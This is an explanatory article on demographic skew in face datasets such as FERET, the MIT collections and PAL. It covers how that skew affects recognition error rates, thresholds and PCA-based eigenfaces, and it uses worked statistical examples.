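# Demographic representation and fairness in face datasets, from FERET and the MIT collections to skin-colour sampling

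## What a face dataset is and how a recognition system uses it

A face dataset is a collection of photographs of faces, usually with labels, that engineers use to train or test software. The labels may identify each person or give attributes such as age, gender and race. Collections range from many photographs of a handful of people to millions of pictures scraped from the web. FERET, which the US Defense Department sponsored in the 1990s, was the first large collection on which rival research groups could all test their programs.

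Several of the datasets that shaped the field show mostly white people, mostly young people or very few people. Software built on these datasets may work less well for people unlike those shown, and its makers may never find out if they test it on the same datasets. A dataset's composition, the share of each demographic group among the people in it, therefore matters. A demographic group here is a set of people who share a recorded race, gender, age band or skin tone, or some combination of these. The shares are based on the number of people rather than pictures, because a hundred photographs of one woman still show only one face.

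Developers use face datasets to train a recognition system, to choose its threshold for a match, and to test it. A demographically skewed dataset does a different kind of harm in each use.

### One comparison, from photograph to decision

Face recognition means deciding whose face a photograph shows by comparing it with other photographs. At an automatic passport gate, for example, a camera photographs the traveller, and software finds the face in the picture and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and does the same with the passport photograph. The software compares the two vectors and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the gate opens.

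NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition software from around the world. Its guide *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the software is 90% sure. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others one from 300 to 10,000, so a threshold that suits one program is meaningless for another. The system's owner picks the threshold, which is a policy decision about how much of one kind of error to accept in order to avoid the other.

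There are two kinds. A false match occurs when the software declares two different people to be the same person. A false non-match occurs when it declares two photographs of one person to show different people. (NIST also calls them false positives and false negatives.) Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, define the two rates at a threshold T in this way:

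- False match rate = pairs of different people scoring T or more ÷ all pairs of different people compared
- False non-match rate = pairs of the same person scoring below T ÷ all pairs of the same person compared

Raising the threshold T reduces false alarms but increases misses. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the program that British police use to search custody photographs, with several thousand searches run against about 180,000 stored images. At a threshold of 0.7, the program found the right person in 99.8% of the searches where that person was in the database, but it also returned someone in 32.6% of the searches where the person was absent. At 0.8, the figures were 99.0% and 2.7%. At 0.9, there were no false alarms, but the program missed about one in twelve of the people who were in the database.

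Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold on that system after learning in September 2024 that it produced more wrong suggestions for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches returning any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

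### Verification, search and who bears the errors

The passport gate performs verification, or one-to-one comparison, which checks whether a traveller is the person she says she is. In a false non-match, the gate refuses a traveller although the passport is hers. She can usually try again or go to a desk, so the harm to her is mostly delay, but a group that the gate refuses more often faces more of it. A false match lets an impostor through, which harms the border agency.

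In a one-to-many search, the operator submits a new photograph (the probe) without a claimed identity, and the software compares it with a stored collection (the gallery). A false match can do grave harm to somebody who took no part in the search. If the software matches a crime-scene picture to the wrong man, the unknown person in the picture is not harmed, but the man whose photograph was in the gallery, perhaps from an old arrest, may become a suspect.

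Searching a gallery also multiplies the chances of error. At a false match rate of 0.00003, a level NIST often sets in its tests, verification software wrongly accepts about one impostor in 33,000. At the same rate, a search that separately compares the probe with 100,000 people of the same sex, age group and region of birth will produce three false matches on average if the person is not in the gallery. Some search programs work differently, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. The gallery's composition also matters, because people who resemble the members of a larger group have more chances of a false match. In NIST's own test gallery, the largest group, women born in East Asia, has nearly nine times as many people as the smallest, women born in West Africa.

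Operators run searches either automatically or with human review. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives a toy example in which a search returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 to 0.016. A "lights out" system with a threshold of 3.0 would accept the top candidate and discard the rest with no human involved. An investigator would set the threshold to zero and look through all eight. With a threshold of zero, the software always returns candidates, so a search for a person outside the gallery returns only wrong people, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the reviewers.

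Police have sometimes misused the results of face searches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested for an assault after a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. The federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June 2026, puts the number at over a dozen. McConvey's (2026) *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated search candidates as probable cause for an arrest when they should have treated them as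 leads to investigate. A better dataset could have made the wrong name less likely to come up, but it would not have corrected how police used the results.

### How a skewed dataset does harm

Developers first train the network by showing it pairs of photographs and adjusting its internal numbers, typically tens of millions of them, so that two pictures of the same person score higher and pictures of different people score lower. The network learns a general way of describing faces, so it can later compare people who were not in the training pictures. Training requires a great many pictures. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of public figures used to train many academic systems, holds ten million images of about 100,000 people. Commercial developers seldom disclose what they use. If a group is under-represented, the network gets little training in telling its members apart, and two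 strangers from that group may receive a high score. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists such under-representation as one possible cause of raised false match rates, which occur even with excellent photographs. False non-matches depend much more on the quality of the photograph, which suffers, for instance, when a camera underexposes dark skin.

The second use of a face dataset is to choose the threshold. The developer or owner scores a large number of pairs of different people and sets the threshold at the score that only the tolerated share of pairs exceeds. The threshold gives that false match rate for people like those in the pairs. Grother reports results for one program that compared men aged 20 to 35 with other men born in the same country, at a single fixed threshold. Two Polish men matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. An owner who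 had set that threshold using only Polish faces would underestimate the false match rate for Ghanaians by a factor of about fifteen. The owner can't easily fix this by giving each group its own threshold, because the system usually has no way to identify the person in the probe photograph before the comparison.

A skewed test dataset hides errors without changing how often the software makes them. If the software fails 1% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for another, a test on 950 people from the first group and 50 from the second gives an overall failure rate of 1.45%. That rate looks respectable but is not accurate for either group. If the test included no one from the second group, the rate would be 1%.

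### Classification and skin segmentation

Face classification software estimates an attribute, such as gender or age band, from a single photograph. Unlike face recognition, it does not compare the photograph with another one. Its developers fix the possible answers in advance, and an error is a wrong label. People often confuse classification with recognition. Grother and colleagues complain that critics widely cited two MIT studies of gender classifiers as evidence about face recognition, which neither study had tested. A finding about one task may be a reason to suspect a similar problem in the other, but the error rates are not transferable.

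Skin segmentation, a simpler task still, marks which pixels of an image show human skin, often as a first step towards finding a face or a hand. Its training examples can be single pixels, each recorded as a colour with the label "skin" or "not skin". Errors include labelling part of a cheek as background or a patch of sand as skin. A table with hundreds of thousands of these pixels may come from only a few hundred photographs. Its colours depend on who was photographed and in what lighting, which is easy to overlook because the table shows no faces.

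### Three meanings of "representative"

People usually respond to a skewed dataset by asking for a representative one. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace more than a century of argument over the word "representative" and find no single precise meaning. Three meanings matter for face datasets.

A dataset may match a population, with each group making up the same share of the dataset as it does of the country or city. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call this the miniature and contrast it with coverage, which requires every relevant group to be present in any proportion. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes two measures, whether groups have nearly equal counts and whether each group reaches some minimum, say 100, regardless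 of the size of the others. For a test set, the sensible minimum is the number of people needed to measure the errors for each group.

An invented example shows how these goals conflict. A city's residents belong to four groups, A to D, which make up 80%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the population. A builder can photograph 1,000 people, twice each, and wants to know how often a system fails to match a person's two pictures. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb for small tests, a system that makes no errors in n independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. The table applies this rule to two ways of choosing the 1,000 people.

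| Group | People, matching the city | Error rate still possible after no errors | People, equal numbers | Error rate still possible after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.4% | 250 | 1.2% |
| B | 150 | 2% | 250 | 1.2% |
| C | 40 | 7.5% | 250 | 1.2% |
| D | 10 | about 30% | 250 | 1.2% |

The dataset that matches the city provides almost no information about group D, because all ten people could pass even if the system fails on more than a quarter of such people. Equal numbers fix that problem, but the plain average then misstates the failure rate for the whole city. If the true failure rates are 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, the system fails 1.34% of the time across the city, but the average over the equal-numbers dataset is 3.75%, nearly three times the true rate. Neither dataset is large enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% in every group, which requires at least 300 people per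 group, or 1,200 in total.

Measuring false matches requires even more people. The builder can form 31,125 pairs of different people from 250 people, but the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000, which is too high to confirm a false match rate of 0.00003. Confirming that rate takes about 450 people in each group. Even that number is optimistic, as Grother and colleagues point out, because the same photograph appears in many pairs, so the trials are not independent.

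A builder who has photographed too many people from a small group can correct the average error rate afterwards by weighting each group's rate by its share of the population, but weighting cannot replace the people missing from group D. This is a reason to fill the small groups in a test set first and weight the results later, provided the builder says which population the weights describe.

The National Physical Laboratory did much the same in its police test. It filled the gallery with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men, then checked who would be wrongly listed first, at a threshold of 0.7, when the person searched for was not in the gallery. With the searches weighted equally across the six groups, Black women made up 37% of these wrongly listed people. With the same software and photographs, their share was 15% when the searches were weighted to the census of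 England and Wales, and 9% when they were weighted to arrest records.

Under any sampling plan, dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer people in each one. If the builder in the invented city also divides each group by sex and into five age bands, the equal-numbers dataset has 25 people in each resulting group. Even if the system made no errors on those 25 people, its true failure rate for that group could still be as high as about 12%.

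## Who was photographed for FERET, and how the counts were reconstructed

FERET (Face Recognition Technology) was a research programme funded by the US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office from 1993 to 1998. The office wanted software to help police, intelligence and security staff identify people from photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* puts the total cost at more than $6.5 million, which covered research contracts, a large collection of photographs and a series of tests. The collectors recorded each person's identity, which the tests required, but did not record sex, race or age. The figures for FERET's demographic composition therefore come from people who looked at the photographs afterwards.

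### Why researchers needed a shared database

When FERET began, papers commonly reported that a program recognised more than 95% of faces, usually in a collection of fewer than 50 people. Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues (1998), in *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms*, explain why these results were of little use. Most research groups had photographed their own subjects under their own conditions, often with every face in the same position in the frame, and few kept their training and test pictures separate. A high score could come from a good program or an easy set of pictures, and outsiders could not tell which.

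Small galleries also made the task easier. A program guessing at random is right once in 50 tries with a gallery of 50 people, and once in 831 with FERET's March 1995 gallery. A few larger collections existed, including one of about 7,500 pictures at MIT, but they were not widely available.

In the first FERET test, in August 1994, MIT's program searched a gallery of 317 people and ranked the right person first for 80% of the probes. This was lower than the earlier 95%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the probes in this test included turned heads and digitally altered pictures. Every program in the test faced the same kinds of difficulty.

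### How the team took the pictures

Harry Wechsler of George Mason University in Virginia and Jonathon Phillips of the Army Research Laboratory directed the collection. Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996) describe the routine in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*. A photographer and two assistants worked at one site for a day or two, usually at the university and sometimes at an Army laboratory. One assistant briefed each volunteer and obtained a signed release form, which US privacy law required. The other told the volunteer which mark on the wall to face. The background was a roll of neutral paper, and people who wore glasses took them off.

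Each sitting produced a set of 5 to 11 pictures. The photographer took two frontal views with different expressions, then profiles and partial turns to each side, and, if time allowed, up to five more at irregular angles. Some volunteers posed again with their glasses on or their hair pulled back. Some also returned for another session, in a few cases more than two years later, and the team called each later set a "duplicate". These return visits let researchers test whether software could recognise someone after a long gap. They also left some people with many more pictures than others, so counting pictures instead of people gives those people more weight.

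The crew had to reassemble its equipment for every session, so the lighting changed from one to the next. When the programs did worse on duplicates in 1995 than in 1994, Phillips and colleagues attributed the drop more to this variation than to the time between visits. If most members of a demographic group in FERET came to the same few sessions, differences in accuracy between that group and others could be partly due to lighting.

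The photographer used 35mm colour film. Kodak scanned it onto compact discs, and the university converted the scans to greyscale images of 256 by 384 pixels. NIST later went back to the discs to produce a colour release, which is the version suited to sampling skin pixels.

The name of each picture file gave the person's identity number, the pose, the date and a few codes for such things as glasses or a changed hairstyle, but no demographic information. The sites give some indication of who could take part, since every volunteer had to be at a Virginia campus or an Army laboratory on one of a few days and be willing to sit for a government face database.

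### What the development pictures represented

The government gave researchers 503 of the 1,564 sets of pictures to develop their programs and kept most of the rest for testing. For the early tests, an official took the pictures to each research group on tape, stayed while the program ran and had the files removed afterwards. The files had random numbers for names, so a program could not match pictures by file name.

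*The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes the development pictures as "representative of the sequestered images", meaning that developers should be able to prepare for the test. In their paper on the database, Phillips and colleagues say that the development and sequestered portions must be similar in quality and quantity, and that a development set of 50 people would not prepare developers for a gallery of 1,000.

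This is good test design, but it concerns only how closely one part of a collection resembles another. If every volunteer had been a 20-year-old white man, a random third of them would still have represented the other two thirds very well. A sample can therefore be representative in FERET's sense without matching a population or including every relevant group.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that "some questions were raised about the age, racial, and sexual distribution" of the database, but wrote that the key issue at that stage was how programs performed on a large number of people. The priority is understandable, since earlier collections typically had fewer than 50 people. Two years later, in the database paper, they warned that anyone choosing a program for a particular use must test it on images representative of that use. But FERET had no demographic labels, so a police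 force or border agency could not have checked it against its own public. By 1998 FERET was the field's de facto standard, and the development portion eventually went to more than 100 groups outside the programme.

### Why the published totals differ

Papers give three sizes for FERET: 14,126 images of 1,199 people, 14,051 images, and 11,338 images of 994 people. They refer to different versions.

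The largest total covers the whole collection when it closed in July 1996. The collection then held 1,564 sets of pictures: one for each of the 1,199 people, plus 365 duplicate sets. The second total is the number of grey images that NIST released on disc in 2001. It is 75 lower, and NIST does not explain the difference on its programme page.

The third is the colour release. A Chinese programming site hosts a repost of NIST's documentation for it, titled *Color FERET人脸数据库说明* ("description of the Color FERET face database"). The documentation accounts for nearly all of the difference between the grey and colour versions.

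| Change from the grey release to the colour release | Images |
|---|---|
| Grey release | 14,051 |
| Pictures of 200 people whose original discs NIST could not find | −2,200 |
| Digitally altered copies, which NIST did not remake | −536 |
| Remainder, probably duplicate files that NIST threw out | −73 |
| Pictures on the discs that nobody had labelled or released before | +96 |
| Colour release | 11,338 |

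The 200 people whose discs are missing formed a separate "b-series", with 11 pictures each. Their absence explains nearly all of the fall from 1,199 people to 994. Corrections to the identity numbers probably explain the rest. Some people in the grey release appeared under two numbers, and in other cases two people shared one.

NIST's *color FERET Database* gives the collection dates as December 1993 to August 1996, while the programme page gives August 1993 to July 1996. The file names support the programme page's start date, because the earliest pictures date from 31 August 1993. The colour release has pictures from 14 dates, ending on 27 June 1996. The missing b-series adds a session on 21 May 1996, bringing the total to the 15 sessions that the programme reported.

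Phillips and colleagues give two sizes for the March 1995 gallery, 831 people in the database paper and 817 in the evaluation paper of the same year. Most outside researchers at that time had only the development portion, which contained 304 people. A result "on FERET" may therefore be based on anywhere from about 300 to 1,199 people, and a reader who wants to know their demographic composition first has to find out which version the researchers used.

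### Labels added from the photographs

Givens, Beveridge and colleagues (2003) give the most detailed published count by person in *A Statistical Assessment of Subject Factors in the PCA Recognition of Human Faces*. They needed labels to study which faces a program recognises easily, and they found that white faces were not the easiest. One viewer looked at pictures of 1,072 FERET subjects and recorded each person's race, sex and age group (young or old). In doubtful cases, the viewer chose White, Male or Young by default.

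The viewer counted 624 men and 448 women. Of these, 720 were white, 143 Asian, 121 African-American and 88 of other races. Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2006), in *Linear and Generalized Linear Models for Analyzing Face Recognition Performance*, again studied 1,072 FERET subjects with the same categories. They probably reused the labels, along with any mistakes in them.

NIST labelled each of the 994 people in the colour release with sex, race and an approximate year of birth, "all surmised retrospectively". It stores these guesses in a folder called "ground_truths", next to facts that the crew recorded on the day, such as the date of the picture. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) tested whether shrinking a photograph to a kilobyte or less harms recognition more for some groups than for others. They also call NIST's labels "dataset-supplied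 ground truth", and they put more weight on them than on a second dataset's labels, which software had estimated. That preference may be reasonable, but NIST's labels are estimates too.

Hurtik and Sochor also tallied the labels, by image. The next table sets their shares beside those from the Givens count.

| Label | Givens and colleagues, share of 1,072 people | Hurtik and Sochor, share of 11,338 images |
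|---|---|---|
| White | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| Asian | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Black or African-American | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| All others | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| Male | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| Female | 41.8% | 35.4% |

Much of the gap between men and women comes from counting pictures instead of people. *Recognizing Gender from Human Facial Regions using Genetic Algorithm* (2017) used one picture each of 987 people from the colour release, 587 men (59.5%) and 400 women. Men in the release have about 12 pictures each on average and women about 10, so counting by image raises the male share by five percentage points. The 59.5% is close to the 58.2% in the Givens count. The Male default therefore probably did little to distort the overall split, though two people looking at the same photographs could make the same mistakes.

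The racial shares are harder to reconcile, especially the Asian share, which is ten percentage points higher by image than by person. Repeat visits could explain the gap. If 13.3% of the people in the colour release were Asian, they would have about 20 pictures each, compared with 10 for everyone else, which is possible but lopsided. The two counts also cover different people, because Givens and colleagues labelled 78 more than the colour release contains. The labellers may also have defined "Asian" differently, or the White default may have caused some Asian people to be counted as white.

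### What the defaults could do to the counts

A mistaken default always adds to the same group, so it can only make FERET look whiter, more male and younger than it was. A face that was doubtful in every respect would be counted as a young white man. Ordinary labelling mistakes go in both directions and may partly cancel out.

The effect on small groups can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of the 720 people counted as white were put there only by default, and that all 50 were Asian. Correcting this would lower the white share only from 67.2% to 62.5%, but it would raise the number of Asian people from 143 to 193, an increase of more than a third. This is why the total for the majority group is the most trustworthy number in the Givens count.

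By all of these counts, FERET was mostly white and had more men than women. Its white share was no higher than that of the United States, which funded it. In the 1990 census, about 80% of Americans were white, 12% Black and 3% Asian, so the Asian share of FERET was at least four times the national share. The comparison is rough because people reported their own race in the census, while a stranger judged it in FERET.

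For measuring errors by group, FERET's greater weakness is that its smaller groups contain so few people. Under the rule of three, a program that made no mistakes in one trial on each of the 720 white people could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.4%. For the 121 African-Americans, the limit is 2.5%. Givens's totals do not break each race down by sex, but if the African-Americans had the same proportion of women as the whole group, about 50 were women, and the limit for them would be 6%.

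### The official breakdown

NIST's colour release of FERET includes a file, breakdown.out, that counts the images and people by race and sex. Another file, subjects.xml, lists the sex, race and approximate birth year of all 994 people, so anyone who has it can also count people by age band, or count a narrower group such as Black women over 40.

These files come with the photographs, and NIST controls who can get them. In the mid-1990s only researchers in the United States could get FERET, because of legal concerns about people's rights to images of their own faces. NIST now takes requests by email and decides them case by case. Its *Color FERET Database Release Agreement* bars researchers from passing the database on and limits them to printing 15 of its images in a publication. Those terms protect the volunteers, but NIST could publish a table of totals on its public web page without identifying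 anyone.

A reader could use the breakdown by person to check whether repeat visits account for the high Asian share of the images. The breakdown leaves out the 200 people in the b-series, and its racial categories are still the ones someone at NIST chose by looking at the pictures.

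## Who is in the MIT and PAL face collections

At least four face collections have come out of MIT, and researchers sometimes call one or another of them "MIT". The smallest shows ten people and the largest shows thousands, so a result on "the MIT faces" is hard to interpret without knowing which collection was used. The PAL database, which two psychologists published in 2004, shows only 576 people, but its makers recorded everyone's age, sex and race and published the full count.

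### Four collections from MIT

The oldest collection comes from Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*. They photographed 16 people in every combination of three head positions, three head sizes and three kinds of lighting, which makes 27 pictures of each person and 432 in all. Their figure of "over 2500" images counts each picture at six resolutions. They did not report anyone's age, sex or race. Gross's (2005) survey of face databases lists 15 people for the MIT set instead of 16.

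By 1994 the MIT Media Lab had a far larger collection, with 7,562 pictures of about 3,000 people. Moghaddam and Pentland (1994), in *Face Recognition using View-Based and Modular Eigenspaces*, call the pictures "mugshots", meaning head-on photographs with controlled lighting and scale. The lab labelled each picture by hand for sex, race, approximate age, expression and features such as hats and beards.

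The MIT-CBCL recognition set dates from the early 2000s. According to Face Recognition Homepage's *Databases*, a directory of face datasets, it shows ten people. The makers fitted a 3D head model to photographs of each person, produced 324 synthetic images from each model, and took 200 test images of each person under varying light, angle and background. The set therefore has more than 5,000 images, but no demographic group in it can have more than ten people.

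Bainbridge, Isola and Oliva's *10k US Adult Faces Database* (2013) has 10,168 photographs and came from research on which faces people remember. The researchers collected detailed measures for 2,222 of the faces, and a software tool lets users select faces by gender, race and other attributes. Users can count the faces in each group among those 2,222, but the proportions may differ among the other 7,946.

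| Collection | People | Pictures | Demographic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenface set | 16 (15 in one survey) | 432, each at six resolutions | None reported |
| Media Lab set | About 3,000 | 7,562 | Hand labels for sex, race and approximate age |
| MIT-CBCL set | 10 | 3,240 artificial and 2,000 for testing, plus the original photographs | None reported |
| 10k US Adult Faces | At most 10,168 | 10,168 | Attributes for 2,222 faces |

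### How eigenfaces work

Researchers used the first two collections to develop and test the eigenface method, which recognises faces with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising many measurements with a few. The method has five steps and is simple enough to show where a dataset's composition affects it.

1. Write each training photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a list of 16,384 numbers.
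2. Average the lists to get an average face, and subtract it from every photograph. What remains is how each face differs from the average.
3. Find the direction in which these differences spread out most. A direction here is a pattern of pixels that become lighter or darker together. Then find the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Displayed as a picture, each direction looks like a ghostly face, so Turk and Pentland called it an eigenface.
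4. Project each face onto the eigenfaces: subtract the average face, multiply the result pixel by pixel with an eigenface, and add up the products. The sum is the face's weight on that eigenface. In many of Turk and Pentland's tests, seven weights replaced the thousands of pixel values.
5. Compare a new face with the stored ones by the distance between their weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The nearest stored person is the match, unless the distance exceeds a threshold, in which case the program reports an unknown person.

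The program also rebuilds the photograph by adding the eigenfaces together in proportion to their weights, then compares the result with the original. If the difference, called the reconstruction error, is too large, the program rejects the picture as not a face. It could therefore reject someone whose features the eigenfaces describe badly before comparing her with anyone.

Sixteen photographs can differ from their average in at most 15 independent directions. Turk and Pentland used this to save computing time by solving a problem with a 16 by 16 matrix instead of a 16,384 by 16,384 one. The same limit means that eigenfaces made from 16 people cannot describe any feature that did not vary among them.

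Turk and Pentland trained the program on one picture of each of 16 people and then tested it on pictures of the same people under other conditions. It was right about 96% of the time when the lighting changed, 85% when the head turned and 64% when the size of the head in the picture changed. A stricter threshold could remove all the errors, but the program then rejected 19%, 39% and 60% of the pictures, respectively, as unknown. The tests measured the effects of lighting and camera distance, not differences between demographic groups, and they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on a much larger group of people.

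Turk and Pentland were nevertheless optimistic that the method would scale. Sirovich and Kirby had shown in 1987 that about 40 eigenfaces could reproduce the faces in a set of 115 photographs, all of white men, with an error of about 2%. Turk and Pentland cited this result and a later paper by Sirovich and Kirby as some evidence that a "relatively small" number of eigenfaces would be enough for a large segment of the population. A similar number might be enough for a mixed population, but the 40 eigenfaces computed from white men might not reproduce other people's faces as accurately.

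### Why the majority gets the better fit

Choosing the directions of greatest spread is mathematically the same as choosing those that make the average squared reconstruction error as small as possible. The average covers all the training pictures, so each group counts in proportion to its share:

Average error = (majority's share × majority's error) + (minority's share × minority's error)

Suppose that 90% of the pictures show a majority group and 10% a minority, and that the program can add only one more eigenface. One candidate would cut the error on each majority face by 2, and the other would cut the error on each minority face by 10. Neither would change the error for the other group.

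| Candidate | Gain at shares of 90% and 10% | Gain at equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the majority's error by 2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Cuts the minority's error by 10 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |

When the majority makes up 90% of the pictures and the minority 10%, PCA picks the first candidate, although the other would help each minority face five times as much. PCA picks the other once the minority makes up more than a sixth of the pictures. If the program keeps only seven eigenfaces, the one that the minority needs may not be among them. With the 90/10 split, the average face is also nine times closer to the average majority face than to the average minority face.

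PCA can fit one group's faces worse than another's even when both groups have equal shares of the sample. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, ran PCA on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of more than 13,000 photographs from the web, and found a higher average reconstruction error for women than for men. The gap was as large as 10% of the total error when they kept 20 directions. It remained when they drew samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely to appear. One group's pictures may vary in more ways, so that a fixed number of eigenfaces describes them less well.

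To separate the two causes, Samadi and colleagues compared each group's error with the lowest error it could have had if the eigenfaces had been chosen for that group alone. They call the difference the group's loss. Ordinary PCA gave women a much higher loss than men, so sharing eigenfaces added to women's error, on top of their faces being harder to describe. The researchers then designed a version of PCA that minimises the larger of the two average losses. With two groups, the best solution gives both the same loss, and their algorithm needs at most one extra direction to match it. On the web photographs, this shared loss fell between the old figures for women and men, so women's loss fell and men's rose. Pelegrina and Duarte (2022), in *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition*, later proposed a simpler search, which made the errors much more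 equal while barely raising the overall error.

A program can identify a face correctly even when it reconstructs it badly. It only needs two people's weights to differ to tell them apart, and a face unlike most others in the gallery may be easy to pick out. Givens and colleagues used a PCA program on FERET and found that the white majority was not the easiest group to recognise. The arithmetic above is a good reason to check a minority's error rates, but not a way to predict them.

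### What the Media Lab labels can show

The Media Lab computed its eigenfaces from a small sample of its 7,562 pictures. The sample had 128 faces according to MIT Media Lab's *Photobook/Eigenfaces Demo* and 100 according to Moghaddam and Pentland. Both descriptions call it "representative". A note that the Media Lab left with its image files describes 100 faces "including all races, both sexes and most age groups", but doesn't give numbers for each group. A group with a 5% share would have had five faces among the 100.

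The lab tested the method on 200 random faces by checking whether the most similar picture in the whole collection showed the same person. It did for all but ten (95%). The lab did not break the result down by group, so all ten mistakes could have come from one small group.

Photobook, the lab's program for browsing the pictures, let users call up groups such as "adult Hispanic females with hats" and then sort the faces by similarity. The labels would have made a breakdown easy, but there appears to be no published tally by race or age. Moghaddam and Pentland say only that the people are "a mix of all age and ethnic groups".

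The lab also turned part of the collection into an exercise for a pattern recognition course, in which students had to build classifiers for attributes such as sex, age group and expression. MIT Media Lab's *Face recognition project* describes files for 2,000 training faces and 2,000 test faces, each with a line of labels such as male, teen, white and serious. Anyone with these files can count how many pictures have each label, but not how many people, because the sample lines give each face a number but nothing to identify the person.

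The instructions say that six faces are missing, that another has no description, and that some labels may be wrong, since two of the women are labelled as having moustaches. Either the sex or the moustache label could be the mistake. These two errors were noticed because the labels contradict each other. A wrong race or age label would usually go unnoticed because it wouldn't contradict another label.

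Lyons and Welti-Santos, two students who took up the exercise, found 22 more files that contained no picture and two at the wrong resolution, as they report in *Facial Feature Recognition and the use of Synthetic Training Data*. They also found many white faces and many adult faces but few Black or teenage faces, though they gave no figures. MIT Media Lab's *Classification of Race*, a results page from the project, shows how well their best classifier did on each racial label before and after they added artificial faces to the training set.

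| Race label | Correct, original training faces | Correct, with artificial faces added |
|---|---|---|
| White | 97% | 85% |
| Black | 13% | 47% |
| Asian | 0% | 69% |
| Hispanic | 0% | 0% |

The original classifier, a neural network, classified almost everyone as white. The students made the artificial faces by flipping pictures left to right and by averaging six to eight faces with the same label, so they added no new people to the dataset. They also switched to a different kind of classifier, so the extra faces may not account for all of the improvement.

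Overall accuracy could have fallen despite the improvement. If the test faces were 80% white, 10% Black, 5% Asian and 5% Hispanic (invented shares, since the real ones are unpublished), it would have dropped from 79% to 76%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would then have kept the earlier classifier, which failed on every Asian face.

### PAL and the missing older faces

Researchers interested in human memory created PAL. Earlier experiments had found that older adults are worse than younger ones at recognising unfamiliar faces, though they remember objects and scenes about as well. But people also remember faces better when the faces resemble their own in race, gender or age, and the experiments had mostly used young faces, often from school and college yearbooks. An older volunteer might do badly because her memory had declined or because she seldom saw young people. To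 tell which, researchers needed old faces as well as young ones.

Existing collections were little help. Some, including the 16-person MIT set, had many pictures of very few people. Others had more people but did not record their ages, and few of those people looked older than 50.

To find people of the right ages, the PAL team went to two student unions, a shopping mall and two festivals for senior citizens, all in northern Ohio and southern Michigan. The team used a banner to invite adults aged 18 to 100 to have their picture taken for science and earn ten dollars. Volunteers signed a consent form and a release, and the team recorded each person's age, sex and race. Everyone posed with a neutral expression in front of a grey screen. The team also photographed 258 of them smiling and 308 in profile, which brought the total to 1,142 pictures.

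The count below is by person. "Other" covers people of Asian, South Asian and Hispanic backgrounds.

| Race and sex | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–69 | 70–93 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 14 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| African-American women | 29 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 63 |
| White men | 62 | 22 | 23 | 46 | 153 |
| White women | 65 | 38 | 82 | 97 | 282 |
| Other men | 38 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
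| Other women | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Everyone | 219 | 76 | 123 | 158 | 576 |

PAL includes many older people, as its makers intended. Nearly half of the people were 50 or older, and the oldest was 93. Its age distribution therefore differs from that of American adults. People aged 70 or over make up 27% of PAL but were only about 12% of American adults in the 2000 census, while those aged 30 to 49 make up 13% of PAL but were about 41% of adults. This age mix is sensible for a study that compares the young with the old, but poor for testing software meant for working-age people.

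### How combined groups empty out

PAL includes only two African-American men aged 70 or over, although its overall totals are reasonably varied. About 15% of the people are African-American, 9% are in the "other" category and 27% are 70 or older. If a program classified both men correctly, its true error rate for such men could still be as high as 78%. This limit comes from an exact calculation, because the rule of three does not work for numbers this small. For white women of the same age, 97 correct answers would put the limit at about 3%. A recognition test that compared neutral with smiling pictures could use only one of the two men, because the other has no smiling picture.

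Of the 52 people in PAL's "other" category, 49 are under 30 and the remaining three are between 50 and 69. PAL therefore has no Asian or Hispanic faces from people in their thirties, forties or seventies. The 49 younger people also come from quite different backgrounds, so there are fewer than 49 examples of any one background.

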